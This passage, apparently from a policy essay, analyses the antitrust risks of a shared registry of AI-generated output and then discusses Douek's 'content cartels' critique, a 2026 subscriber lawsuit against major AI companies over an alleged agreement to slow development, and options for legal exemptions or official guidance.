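| Risk | How it could arise | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting out small or foreign developers | Members vote on applicants, or set fees and conditions that few can meet | Open, published criteria that an independent body applies |
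| Agreeing on what to suppress | Members promise to remove everything that matches | Separate decisions by each member on every match |
| Leaking commercial data | Members can see or work out how much their rivals generate | An independent operator and yes-or-no answers |

Open criteria would prevent the AP's mistake, but they can still exclude some developers. If every member had to log all of its system's output, no developer that lets people run its model on their own computers could qualify. A fairer rule would accept such a developer if it logged the output of any service it ran itself. Fees could depend on the number of entries, so a start-up would pay less than Google.

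The registry can reduce the risk of joint suppression by recording only where content came from. An entry stating that a company's system generated a picture involves no opinion about the picture, whereas GIFCT's labels classify what people may be punished for posting. A newspaper, a social network and a court could all get the same match and use it differently. Members should also avoid monitoring how often each of them removes matched content, since that would put pressure on those that removed less.

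Commercial data could leak in less obvious ways. If a registry had two members and published its monthly total, each could subtract its own entries to learn the other's output. Searches could also reveal market shares. Suppose a company submits 100,000 recent web pages to a registry that names the source of each match, and 6,000 match one rival's log and 2,000 match another's. If the search works equally well for both logs, the company learns that the first rival's system produced about three times as much (to within about 5%) of the published text as the second's.

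An independent operator could keep the totals confidential, and yes-or-no answers would hide the split between rivals. But an editor often needs to know which company's system made a picture to ask for more information. The operator could name the company only to vetted investigators, or limit how many searches each user may run.

This leak may not matter much, because anyone can already use public watermark detectors that identify the company to estimate market shares for images. Exact daily volumes, broken down by country or type of customer, would be far more sensitive.

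The operator has to be independent in practice as well as formally. The AP was a separate organisation with its own staff, but its members controlled the rules. An operator with a board of AI company executives would have the same weakness, and one that sold its own AI products would see its competitors' data.

### Content cartels

Competition law deals mainly with harm to markets, but the legal scholar Evelyn Douek raised a broader objection in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She used "content cartels" to mean arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. Her examples include GIFCT and joint action against foreign influence campaigns.

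Douek is concerned with accountability as much as prices. When one platform removes a post, the author can complain to that platform and perhaps publish the post elsewhere. When several platforms rely on a shared decision, the author may not know who made it or where to appeal, and may have nowhere else to publish. Cooperation can also make a decision look more legitimate than it is, because several companies seem to have reached the same view independently. She wants more transparency, independent scrutiny and ways to challenge mistakes.

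The main reply to critics of this cooperation is that small platforms gain most from shared lists. Reviewing content is largely a fixed cost. If a team of specialists costs $1 million a year, a platform with a billion users pays a tenth of a cent per user, while one with a million users pays $1. Large companies can manage without a shared list, so banning cooperation could strengthen the companies that critics most distrust.

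Douek accepts that platforms sometimes need to cooperate, so the disagreement is mostly about the conditions for doing so. NCMEC's list shows that a holder can share entries with many companies and still bring in outside auditors. GIFCT helps small platforms too, but it publishes too little for outsiders to check its decisions. A shared list is worth having because it helps small platforms, but that is a weak reason to keep it closed to scrutiny.

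Antitrust cases are unlikely to supply that scrutiny. A cooperative can expel a member without a hearing, as Pacific found, and a user who never belonged to it has even less protection. A plaintiff must also have suffered commercial harm of the kind antitrust law is meant to prevent. The Justice Department distinguished the TNI's critics, who say they lost income as publishers, from failed presidential candidates who had sued over exclusion from a debate, because the candidates' suit concerned a political contest. A news channel that lost advertising because of a wrong entry in a shared database might therefore have a case, but an activist who lost a video of a protest probably would not, even though that loss could be more serious.

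### The subscriber suit against AI companies

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California over the companies' cooperation on safety. They want to represent paid subscribers across the United States.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the alleged agreement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow AI development together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea the same day. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

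The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began earlier, citing a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing its own work for safety reasons or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

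The plaintiffs first have to persuade a judge that the executives made an agreement. US courts require more than parallel behaviour, because competitors often respond to the same events in similar ways. Public statements of support made on the same day suggest an agreement, but they could also be separate opinions about a widely discussed essay. If there was an agreement to slow down, the companies would find it harder to defend themselves, because the agreement would limit the quality of what they sell.

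An output registry could reduce competition on privacy, though it would not slow AI development. Some customers pay for services that store nothing. When a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats in 2025, customers who disliked this could look for a provider that still deleted them. They would lose that choice if all the large companies agreed to log every answer for a year. Such a deal could resemble the Indiana dentists' agreement to stop offering a service that customers wanted. Companies could reduce the risk by agreeing only on how to search whatever logs exist, and letting each company decide whether to keep logs and for how long. This would leave gaps in the registry, but companies could still compete on privacy.

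### Exemptions and official guidance

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and suggested that the US government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law.

Instead of granting an exemption, regulators could publish guidance on which admission rules, retention periods and search results are acceptable, and revise it as the technology changed. An exemption would be harder to correct. If it covered the whole registry, it might also protect a vote that excluded a competitor, and in that case an applicant in TikTok's position would lose its best legal argument.

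But guidance doesn't bind judges or private plaintiffs. Even if the Justice Department approved a registry, subscribers could still sue its members. In the EU, companies can ask the Commission for informal advice on new questions, but that advice doesn't bind the courts either.

US law already gives partial antitrust protection to organisations that develop technical standards. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must judge their standards work by the rule of reason instead of treating it as automatically illegal. An organisation that notifies the authorities of its activities can also limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. Congress could offer similar protection to registry operators that meet published conditions on access and confidentiality. An excluded developer could still sue, but a single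 mistake would be less likely to bankrupt a small non-profit operator.
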